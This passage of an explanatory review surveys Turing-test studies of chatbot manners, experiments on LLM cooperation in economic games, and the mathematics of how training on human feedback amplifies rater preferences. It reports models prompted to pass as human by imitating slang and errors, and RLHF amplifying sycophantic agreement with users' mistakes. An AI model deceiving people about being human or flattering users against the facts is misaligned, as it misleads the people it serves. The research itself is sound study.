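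Believing that bots are polite did not help players spot vulgar ones, which they identified barely more often than chance. AI21 Labs had designed its bots to cause this sort of confusion, and gave each a character and a way of behaving. "Henry", a veterinarian from Honolulu, was kind, caring and reluctant to swear, but his prompt included an instruction to send people rudely to Google if they asked factual questions. "Maria", a production worker from Rio de Janeiro, was both sassy and nice. Some bots left the chat when a player offended them. The bots' manners are therefore evidence of their designers' instructions, not of how chatbots normally talk.

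The last four rows of the table concern the guesser's own manners, which makes them harder to interpret. Very polite players guessed "human" more often whoever the partner was, so they were better than average at recognising people and worse at recognising bots. With people and bots weighted equally, their overall accuracy was almost the same as the average player's, at 66.6 per cent against 66.5. Players may also be more courteous because they already think the partner is a person.

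Rude players were right 69.9 per cent of the time by the same calculation, about three points better than average. Provoking a partner may draw out a revealing reply. But people could play as often as they liked, so the rude players may also have been more experienced. The researchers did not compare players who judged by their partner's manners with players who judged by something else, which they would have needed to do to test whether politeness is a good clue.

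### What judges gave as their reasons

Jones and Bergen ran 1,023 games of a three-party test and asked the judges to explain their verdicts. They released the study as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Dolan (2026) covered it for PsyPost that May in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

The table below shows the percentage of games in which judges took each witness for a human. For 2023, it gives the result for each model's best prompt. The two-party figures come from Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) and their 2024 experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. The three-party figures come from a UC San Diego press release, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

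| Witness | 2023, two-party | 2024, two-party | Three-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | – | – | 73 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona prompt | – | – | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona prompt | – | – | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona prompt | – | – | 38 |
| GPT-4o without persona prompt | – | – | 21 |
| GPT-4 with persona prompt | 49.7 | 54 | – |
| GPT-3.5 with persona prompt | 20 | 50 | – |
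| ELIZA | 22 | 22 | 23 |
| Humans | 66 | 67 | – |

If judges could not tell a program from a person, they would pick the program as the human in 50 per cent of three-party games. They picked GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt in 73 per cent, so they were not simply guessing, and whatever clues they used misled them more often than they helped.

Without the persona prompt, the same model lost 64 per cent of its games, and GPT-4o lost 79 per cent. An assistant's ordinary way of writing seems to help judges identify it, but politeness is only one part of that style. Judges could have produced much the same results by relying on long messages and perfect spelling.

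UC San Diego reports that models can also pass in fifteen-minute conversations but gives no rates, so the extra ten minutes may still have helped the judges somewhat.

Jones and Bergen analysed 4,730 games from the 2023 experiment, which was open to the public online, and sorted 709 of the reasons that judges gave. About 35 per cent concerned linguistic style, and 27 per cent concerned social and emotional traits such as humour or personality. In the 2024 experiment, which had 500 paid participants, 43 per cent of reasons concerned linguistic style, 24 per cent social and emotional traits, and only 10 per cent knowledge and reasoning. Neither set of figures has a separate category for politeness. The 2024 figures count tone as linguistic style, together with spelling, grammar and capital letters, so the 43 per cent doesn't show what share of judges relied on politeness.

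One of the more specific reasons judges gave in 2023 for deciding that a witness was human was that it had been uncooperative. Here, that meant refusing to play along in a chat, which is unrelated to cooperation in the economic games, but it fits the idea that people expect a machine to be obliging.

Judges in both experiments often gave an informal tone as their reason for deciding that a witness was human, but they also judged some witnesses to be machines for being too informal or seeming to force a persona. In 2023, judges cited an informal tone more often when they mistook a machine for a person than when they correctly identified a person. They cited slang and abbreviations frequently for the mistaken verdicts and rarely for the correct ones.

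The 2024 experiment also measured how accurate judges were with different lines of questioning. They were right in 78 per cent of games where they asked about logic or maths and 75 per cent of those where they asked about human experiences. Accuracy was highest, at 80 per cent, when the judge accused the witness of being an AI, though judges probably make that accusation after becoming suspicious. Jones and Bergen note that these are all correlations, but the results suggest that judges would do better to ask a maths question than to rely on politeness as a clue.

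ELIZA, the strangest case, matches patterns in what a person types and answers from a script in the manner of a psychotherapist. It has had no training on human ratings, yet in 2023 it did better than every version of GPT-3.5. In the three-party test it won slightly more often than GPT-4o, which was built about sixty years later, but the difference of two percentage points is too small to mean much.

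One judge thought that an AI would not "be so rude", and I am guessing that this was a reaction to ELIZA's habit of turning questions back on people. The judge's belief may well have been correct about modern assistants, but it led to the wrong verdict because ELIZA is a different kind of machine. Most judges were not fooled. In the 2024 experiment, those who identified ELIZA mainly pointed to its unnatural replies and its failure to follow the conversation.

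### What a persona prompt changes

It is tempting to read the difference between 36 and 73 per cent as the effect of making GPT-4.5 less polite. The persona prompt changed far too many things at once for that. The best prompt from 2023, which Jones and Bergen adapted for their 2024 experiment, shows in detail what such a prompt can contain:

| Feature | What the 2023 prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| Length | Very short replies, with a word or two instead of a full sentence |
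| Spelling and punctuation | Mostly lower case, little punctuation, frequent typing errors |
| Vocabulary | Occasional swearing and modern slang, but no dated slang |
| Knowledge | Not very knowledgeable, bad at maths, only a few languages |
| Mood | Young, silly, and not trying hard to prove anything |
| Manner | Blunt and sassy, sometimes teasing and sometimes flattering |

Only the swearing and the last row have much to do with politeness, and the last row is mixed. The prompt's instructions were that the model might make fun of the interrogator, but might also flatter them and would play along. A model that followed these instructions could be rude in one message and charming in the next.

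The other rows could explain the result without any change in manners. An assistant that writes three well-punctuated paragraphs about the weather would seem like a machine even if it were rude. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing how much they knew. Jones listed "tone, directness, humor and fallibility" as human traits that the models could imitate, and only directness is clearly related to politeness.

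Jones and Bergen varied single features in two small experiments in 2023. In one, they changed how many spelling and grammar errors they told the model to make. With the best prompt, judges took the model for human in 50 per cent of games when it was told to make some errors and in 35 per cent when it was told to make few, although the second figure comes from only 57 games. In the other experiment, they changed the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 reduced the same prompt's success rate from 50 to 30 per cent.

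A setting unrelated to character changed the results by twenty points, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting any single line of the prompt. Some other prompts from that year had "sardonic" in their names and succeeded in 20 to 35 per cent of games. They might have been expected to do best if rudeness were all that mattered, but names are a poor guide to what a prompt contained, and the prompts differed in other ways.

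To isolate politeness, researchers would need two prompts that set the same reply length, spelling and limits on knowledge. One would tell the witness to thank people and soften its disagreements, and the other would tell it not to. Judges would then question both versions. Neither of the small experiments in 2023 did this, and the three-party test compared a whole persona with no persona. Until someone runs such a test, nobody can say how much of the 37-point difference comes from politeness.

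The effect of a persona also depends on the model and on the judges. The 2023 prompt that succeeded in half of its games with GPT-4 succeeded in only 14 per cent of 28 games with GPT-3.5. When Jones and Bergen tried one of the prompts from *Human or Not?* with GPT-4, it succeeded in 21 per cent of 43 games. The bots in *Human or Not?* passed as human about 40 per cent of the time overall, but their judges had two minutes instead of five and were also trying to prove that they were human themselves.

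In the study of social media replies, Pagan and colleagues compared prompts with and without a persona description of the user. Adding the description left most models as easy to detect as before, or slightly easier. The descriptions summarized real people and did not tell the model to be blunt and careless. The judge was also a program trained on thousands of labelled replies, while a human judge in a five-minute chat has no such training and may notice only the slang.

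### When the judge knows the person

Judges in all of these tests question strangers, so they can only compare a witness with their idea of people in general. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used friends as judges instead, in a test they call the Personal Imitation Game. A program based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated the paper's lead author in a group chat, using ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. The friends had known him for two to thirteen years and did not know that an AI was taking part.

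In seven of ten games, the judges chose the program over a human friend who was also imitating the author. They chose it over the author himself in seven of twenty games. With so few games, neither result is distinguishable from guessing.

The study does not measure politeness, but one judge used it as a clue. He called the other player incompetent and got no response, which he found suspicious because the real author "would've pushed back". Wellyanto and colleagues think the instruction in their prompt to keep to the topic of the conversation may have discouraged the model from arguing. The judge's comment is a single remark, and other judges noticed different things, such as too many emojis and the same greeting three times.

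The remark is still useful because it shows that a judge needs to know how a person usually behaves to use politeness well as a clue. This judge knew how his friend usually reacts to an insult, so the friend's silence was informative. Silence from a stranger would have been much less informative, because plenty of people ignore an insult from someone they have never met.

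## How cooperation varies from model to model

Not all chatbots are more cooperative than people. Some models cooperate on every first move, while others hardly ever cooperate. The two that Mei and colleagues tested in 2023 were among the more generous. One of them, GPT-4, also behaved quite differently when other researchers described a similar game in other words.

### Twenty-five models in the same games

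Affonso (2026), in the April preprint *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and a dinner at which each guest orders a cheap or an expensive meal and the group splits the bill. Most games ran for ten rounds, and the prompt gave that number at the start. The options had neutral labels, such as J and F, and appeared in random order, so a model could not pick the cooperative one by its name or position.

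The average cooperation rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites a meta-analysis of prisoner's dilemmas played only once, in which about 37 per cent of people cooperated. Fourteen models cooperated more often than that and eleven less often.

That count is rough. A caption in the paper gives 1.5 and 71.5 per cent as rates for the prisoner's dilemma, but the underlying table pools all ten games. The people in the meta-analysis also met each partner only once, while the models knew they would meet the same partner ten times, which encourages early cooperation. Still, no reasonable human baseline would make GPT-5 Nano more cooperative than people.

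The low scores probably aren't due to a poor understanding of games in general. In coordination games, where both players gain by making matching choices, the models' rates were much closer together, between 62 and 85 per cent.

### Opposite trends at OpenAI and Google

Newer versions of the same product often cooperated at very different rates from older ones. The table gives Affonso's average for each version, in per cent.

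| Product line | Older to newer versions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5, GPT-5 Mini 6.3 |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1, GPT-5 Nano 1.5 |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7, GPT-5.3 23.0, GPT-5.4 48.4 |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3, Gemini 2.5 28.5, Gemini 3 56.8 |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2, Gemini 3.1 35.7 |

OpenAI's small models became less cooperative and Google's Flash models became more so. The cooperation rate fell eightfold within OpenAI's Mini line and tenfold within its Nano line. Affonso describes the decline as 33-fold because he compares a Mini with a Nano. Defection rose from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 94 per cent in GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double, so Affonso is wrong to warn that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often.

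The larger models don't follow these trends, so extrapolating from the small models would have given wrong predictions for the newest model from each company in the study. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro.

Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of how much a model cooperates. But OpenAI's models differ by up to 52 percentage points and Google's by up to 49, so knowing that a model comes from one of these companies does little to predict its score. The evidence for this conclusion comes mainly from Anthropic, whose four larger models all scored between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent. Anthropic's two smaller models, versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, scored about 40 per cent.

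Part of Anthropic's lead comes from the choice of opponents. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones and including both Haikus, played each other as well as fixed strategies, which are programmed rules such as "always defect". The nine larger models played only the fixed strategies. Opus 4.6's opponent had cooperated in the previous round 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Haiku 4.5's. Both models mostly cooperated after cooperation and defected after defection. If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus did, its cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 51 per cent instead of 37, and the gap between them would have shrunk from 31 percentage points to 17. This correction is rough because some of the fixed strategies react to the other player, so Opus may have prompted part of the cooperation it met by cooperating itself.

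Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash were the most cooperative of the sixteen models that faced each other, followed by the two Haiku models.

### First moves compared with averages

These averages cover every round and depend on how the partner plays, whereas the 2024 study's figure of 91.7 per cent is the share of GPT-4 sessions that opened with cooperation. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that models have become much less cooperative since. For example, a tit-for-tat player that starts by cooperating opens every game with cooperation. Over ten rounds, it cooperates 100 per cent of the time with a partner who always cooperates but only 10 per cent of the time with one who always defects, so its average over those two partners is 55 per cent.

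In the first round, a model has no earlier move to react to, so its opponent cannot affect the result. Affonso gives round-by-round figures for nine of the 25 models. The table below shows these figures as percentages, along with how often each model cooperated just after its opponent cooperated or defected.

| Model | Average | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After cooperation | After defection |
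|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 90.4 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
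| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

In the classroom data from the 2024 study, 45.1 per cent of people cooperated in the first round. Seven of these nine models cooperated more often than that, and two cooperated far less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average cooperation rate is slightly below the 37 per cent that people reach in one-shot games, yet it cooperated in the first round more often than the classroom players did.

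Even the first-round comparison is imperfect, because the payoffs and the number of rounds differ from those in the classroom game and the first-round figures still combine several games. There are no first-round figures for GPT-5.4, so we cannot tell from its average of 48.4 per cent whether it opens more or less cooperatively than GPT-4 did.

### Reciprocity and the last round

Two players can have the same average cooperation rate for different reasons. An unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating even with someone who defects. A reciprocator answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. A third kind cooperates only while its partner can still punish a defection, and stops when the game is about to end.

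None of Affonso's 25 models cooperated unconditionally. Mistral's small model Ministral 14B had the highest rate of cooperation just after an opponent's defection, at 24.1 per cent. The large Claude models came close to tit-for-tat, while GPT-5 Nano defected whatever its opponent had done. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the most unusual. It cooperated after 22.2 per cent of defections but only 14.3 per cent of cooperative moves, so an opponent would have gained nothing by cooperating with it.

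Behaviour in the last round distinguishes reciprocity from cooperation that depends on the threat of punishment. If both players know which round is the last, a selfish player defects in it, since nobody can retaliate. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same reasoning, which economists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round. People follow it only in part, and typically 10 to 20 per cent of them still cooperate in the last round.

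The models showed three patterns:

- **Cooperation to the end.** Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56 to 59 per cent of last rounds, far more often than people do.
- **Cooperation until the last round.** Gemini 3 Pro went from 54.1 per cent in round 9 to zero in round 10.
- **Defection throughout.** GPT-5 Nano never reached 3 per cent in any round.

A model's developer does not reliably predict which of these patterns it follows. In the last round, cooperation collapsed in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, as it did in Google's models, and fell by almost half in Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5.

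Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, noting that their written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Affonso also allows a less interesting explanation, that these models don't apply backward induction to the choice. Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 93 per cent of its opponents' cooperative moves and 5 per cent of their defections. If six in ten opponents had cooperated in round 9, the same habit would produce a last-round cooperation rate of about 57 per cent, which matches the observed rate. On this explanation, the model reciprocates in the last round as it does in earlier ones, though it still gives up points that a selfish player would have taken.

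### Forgiveness in longer games

The rates in the table cannot show whether a model holds a grudge. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they almost never cooperated right after a defection. The label compares them to grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the first defection and then never again. But tit-for-tat also defects right after a defection, and the two strategies differ only after the opponent returns to cooperating.

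In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated after that first defection. Renaming the options, reordering them or changing points to dollars or coins made no difference. When told in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points.

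When the prompt added that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, the result changed, and GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3. People also forgive more readily when they know a defection could have been an accident.

In the 2024 study, by contrast, GPT-4 usually went back to cooperating even after two defections in a row. GPT-4 had the helpful-assistant instruction in that study, whereas Akata and colleagues described only the payoffs. They also set the temperature to zero, so that GPT-4 always gave its most probable answer, and limited that answer to a single letter. Any of these differences could explain why GPT-4 was forgiving in one experiment and unforgiving in the other.

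Another way to look for unconditional cooperation is to use random opponents. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had three models play 100-round dilemmas against opponents that cooperated with a fixed probability, whatever the model did. They varied this probability from zero to one and repeated each game 100 times. They prompted the models to collect as many points as possible in the long run. They also quizzed them on the rules and the history of the game, and accuracy was mostly between 80 and 100 per cent.

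A random opponent doesn't respond to the other player's moves, so cooperating with it never helps. A person might need many rounds to notice this, but 100 should be enough. Even so, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating after most defections as long as the opponent defected less than 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3, Meta's newer model, was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated.

The study's title fits two of its three models, because Fontana and colleagues considered Llama 3 more like people. They compared all three with earlier research on human players, not with people who faced the same random opponents.

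### Models that reason before they answer

Since late 2024, companies have sold reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Two 2025 studies found that these models cooperated less than ordinary ones.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title from a 2012 study in which people who decided quickly gave more than people who took their time. Li and Shirado first tested GPT-4o, an ordinary model, in a one-shot public goods game with four players and 100 trials per condition. It contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent when it had to reason in fifteen steps first. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again reduced its cooperation by 58 per cent.

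GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one five-step trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The prompt contained no instruction to be self-interested. The model seems to have treated the game as a problem with a correct answer, and to have treated the choice with the highest payoff for itself as that answer.

Li and Shirado then compared pairs of ordinary and reasoning models from four companies. The table shows how many of 100 points each model gave away in the dictator game, and how many times in 100 trials it cooperated in the two other games.

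| Model | Dictator game, average gift | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32.1 | 96 | 93 |

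These games have only one round, so comparing their prisoner's dilemma figures with the human rate of about 37 per cent is fairer than comparing Affonso's averages with it. Four of the eight models cooperated far more often than people, and four far less often. The prompt told the models that they were taking part in a study, not that they were helpful assistants, so GPT-4o did not need the assistant instruction to cooperate.

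All four reasoning models were less cooperative than their non-reasoning counterparts, but in the prisoner's dilemma the difference was 79 points for the OpenAI pair and only four for the Claude pair. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, defected in 97 of 100 trials, although it gave away nearly half its points as dictator. Models can therefore defect without reasoning, and the Claude result shows that reasoning doesn't always lead to defection.

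GPT-4o and o1 also played ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, without being told how many rounds there would be. Groups of only GPT-4o kept cooperating and earned an average of 3,932 points. Groups of only o1 cooperated about 20 per cent of the time and earned 740. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5 per cent and ended below 50, as GPT-4o cooperated less and o1 somewhat more. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

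The other study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gave its players a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy chose a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the group with sanctions could spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away. The human figure comes from a 2006 experiment that the researchers based their design on.

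| Player | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Contributions of 5 or fewer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 |
| People | 18.3 | – |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 29.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51.4 |
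| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69.3 |

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model, but only Llama contributed more than people. People may have had a stronger reason to contribute, because they punished each other more often than they rewarded each other. All the models used rewards more often than punishments, and GPT-4o almost never punished, so its copies contributed two thirds of their tokens with little risk of punishment.

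The average contribution from OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as it spent more effort on reasoning, so more reasoning did not always mean less cooperation. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does the o1-preview figure, so it could easily be a fluke.

Affonso's results also give reason to doubt that reasoning consistently makes models less cooperative. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without extended thinking and 39.3 per cent with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the figures were 28.5 and 26.5 per cent. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more often than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6 per cent against 31.0. Affonso collected written explanations from the ordinary models too. If they wrote these before choosing, they were also reasoning to some extent, which might have narrowed the gap. On present evidence, training a model to reason can sharply reduce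 its cooperation but does not reliably do so.

### Small open models and human players

In October 2026, two high-school students published a comparison that does use matching human data, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026). They had five small open models play 100 rounds, with the payoffs and the blue and yellow options from a 2022 experiment on people. The partner stayed the same in one condition, and in the other they told the model in the prompt that its partner would keep changing.

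People cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing ones, which makes sense because a stranger who will not return cannot reward cooperation later. The models mostly failed to adjust in this way. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Google's Gemma 7B fell only from 93 to 88 per cent. Microsoft's Phi Mini did the opposite of people, rising from 28 to 50 per cent.

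All five models cooperated more than people when partners changed, and four did when the partner stayed the same. The exception was Phi, which cooperated at half the human rate, although Gao and Raffo at one point describe it as relatively close to people. They ran no statistical tests. Their prompt told the models that they were human decision-makers with a limited ability to work out the best strategy, and it's hard to know how this affected their choices.

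Qwen cooperated in every round but never faced a defection, so the experiment did not test whether its cooperation was unconditional. It earned 300 points in each condition, which is possible only if its partner also cooperated in all 100 rounds. The model was also not generous in every game. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found that Qwen 2.5-7B gave away an average of only $15 of $100 as the dictator in a dictator game before they altered its internal activity.

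### The same model in different experiments

Several models appear in more than one of these studies, and their results can be almost impossible to reconcile.

| Model | More cooperative result | Less cooperative result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Cooperated in 96 of 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas (Li and Shirado) | Cooperated in 12.8% of first rounds (Affonso) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Contributed 94% of its tokens (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | Cooperated 19.9% of the time (Affonso) |
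| DeepSeek-R1 | Cooperated 36.6% of the time (Affonso) | Cooperated in 0 of 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas (Li and Shirado) |

The differences between the games probably don't fully explain the results. Gemini 2.0 Flash had more reason to open with cooperation in Affonso's ten-round games than in a one-round game, but it did so much less often in the ten-round games. Wording may matter more. Li and Shirado described the choice as giving points to a partner or keeping them, which makes the kind option obvious. Affonso's prompt used letters for the options and listed the payoffs for each pair. Yet DeepSeek-R1 always defected when choosing between giving and keeping, and cooperated more than a third of the time when given letters and payoffs. If wording is the cause, it affects different models in opposite directions, so no single prompt can show how cooperative models are in general.

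## How training on human feedback changes a model's replies

The usual explanation for polite and cooperative chatbots depends on four premises:

1. Training on human feedback amplifies whatever raters favour.
2. Raters favour polite and accommodating answers.
3. The disposition that results carries over to choices in games.
4. No other cause accounts for the difference between chatbots and people as well.

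If raters prefer polite replies and training amplifies that preference, that would be enough to explain why chatbots are polite, but not why GPT-4 gave away half its money, unless a habit of speech also affects choices. The premise that training amplifies raters' preferences is the easiest to check because part of it follows from the mathematics of the training method.

### From raters' choices to a score

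OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, made the procedure standard. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they made it from GPT-3, a base model. Developers have since changed the recipe a good deal, but the usual explanation still assumes these steps:

1. **Example answers.** About 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
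2. **Comparisons.** For another set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs.
3. **Reward model.** From these pairs, the reward model learned to give the preferred answer the higher score.
4. **Optimisation.** The chatbot answered prompts from a set of 31,000, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted it towards answers with high scores. Nobody rated anything at this stage.

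The contractors often disagreed, with any two making the same choice 72.6 per cent of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6 per cent. Raters' preferences are therefore only tendencies, and their effect on a model's replies depends on how training treats them.

InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful replies. The reduction may partly reflect better instruction-following, which was the main purpose of the training, rather than a general tendency to be more polite.

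To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it in this form:

probability that raters prefer A to B = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, because adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters prefer a polite reply to a curt one 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap is 0.405. If raters are evenly split, the gap is zero.

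### The objective and its optimum

A chatbot trained only to maximise the score could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the one trained on example answers:

objective = average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is a standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the tuned model's replies, of the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its starting probability. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how heavily change is penalized, so a small β allows the model to move further from its starting point to increase reward.

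One set of probabilities gives the highest possible value of this objective:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of starting probability × exp(reward / β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the optimum, shifting a tiny amount of probability from one reply to another can't improve the objective, so the logarithm of each new probability must equal the logarithm of the starting probability, plus reward / β, plus a constant that is the same for every reply. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the formula.

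### How a 60 per cent preference becomes a 98 per cent habit

Suppose a starting model gives polite and curt replies equally often, and raters prefer the polite one 60 per cent of the time. Let the reward be 0 for a curt reply and 0.405 for a polite one.

At β = 1, exp(0.405) is 1.5, so at the optimum the tuned model gives 1.5 polite replies for every curt one. It is polite 60 per cent of the time, which matches the raters. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(4.05), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 57.7. The tuned model then gives 57.7 polite replies for every curt one and is polite 98.3 per cent of the time.

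The table shows how the objective values four possible habits.

| Polite replies | Average reward | Divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.203 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| 60% | 0.243 | 0.020 | 0.223 | 0.241 |
| 98.3% | 0.399 | 0.607 | −0.208 | 0.338 |
| 100% | 0.405 | 0.693 | −0.288 | 0.336 |

Raters picked the curt reply 40 per cent of the time, but the reward model always scores the polite reply higher, so each further polite reply adds to the average reward. Going from half polite to always polite increases the average reward by 0.203. It also adds 0.693 to the divergence, but the penalty for that is less than 0.07 at β = 0.1. The penalty is then just large enough that the model still gives a few curt replies.

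Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that at 0.1, an 80 per cent preference for one reply over another leads the model to choose that reply 99.9999 per cent of the time. By the same formula, at 0.01 a preference of only 51 per cent leads the model to choose it about 98 per cent of the time. These figures assume that rewards are on the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry formula. The scale matters because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

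Amplification is partly intentional. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a good assistant should not repeat half the time. Raters disagreed in 37 per cent of cases in the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of this disagreement may be random error. If so, following the majority removes mistakes, as a vote would. Disagreement about manners is different, because the 40 per cent who chose the curt reply may like brisk answers, and the tuned model would give them one less than 2 per cent of the time.

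### What the starting model contributes

The optimum multiplies the probabilities the model had before training. With the same reward gap and β = 0.1, a model that starts out polite 10 per cent of the time ends up polite 87 per cent of the time. A model that starts at 0.1 per cent reaches only 5.5 per cent, and one that starts at zero stays at zero.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Optimisation makes a trait more common exactly when the starting model's replies with that trait have a higher average exp(reward / β) than its other replies. They conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias but doesn't create one, so the bias has to come from the reward.

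This condition amounts to comparing average rewards when β is large, but a few exceptional replies can matter more than the average when β is small. Suppose that one curt reply in a hundred is so apt that its reward is 1, meaning raters prefer it to a polite reply 64 per cent of the time. At β = 1, the tuned model is still polite about 60 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, it is polite only 21 per cent of the time, because the multiplier for the apt curt replies has grown to about 22,000. So even if raters generally prefer polite replies, the tuned chatbot may not be polite.

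Shapira and colleagues also tested amplification on real models, using agreement with a user's mistake as the trait. They had an instruction-tuned model write several answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on questions where the reward model tended to score agreement above correction, and rarer where it tended to score correction higher. The model also agreed with mistakes more often after it was tuned with PPO.

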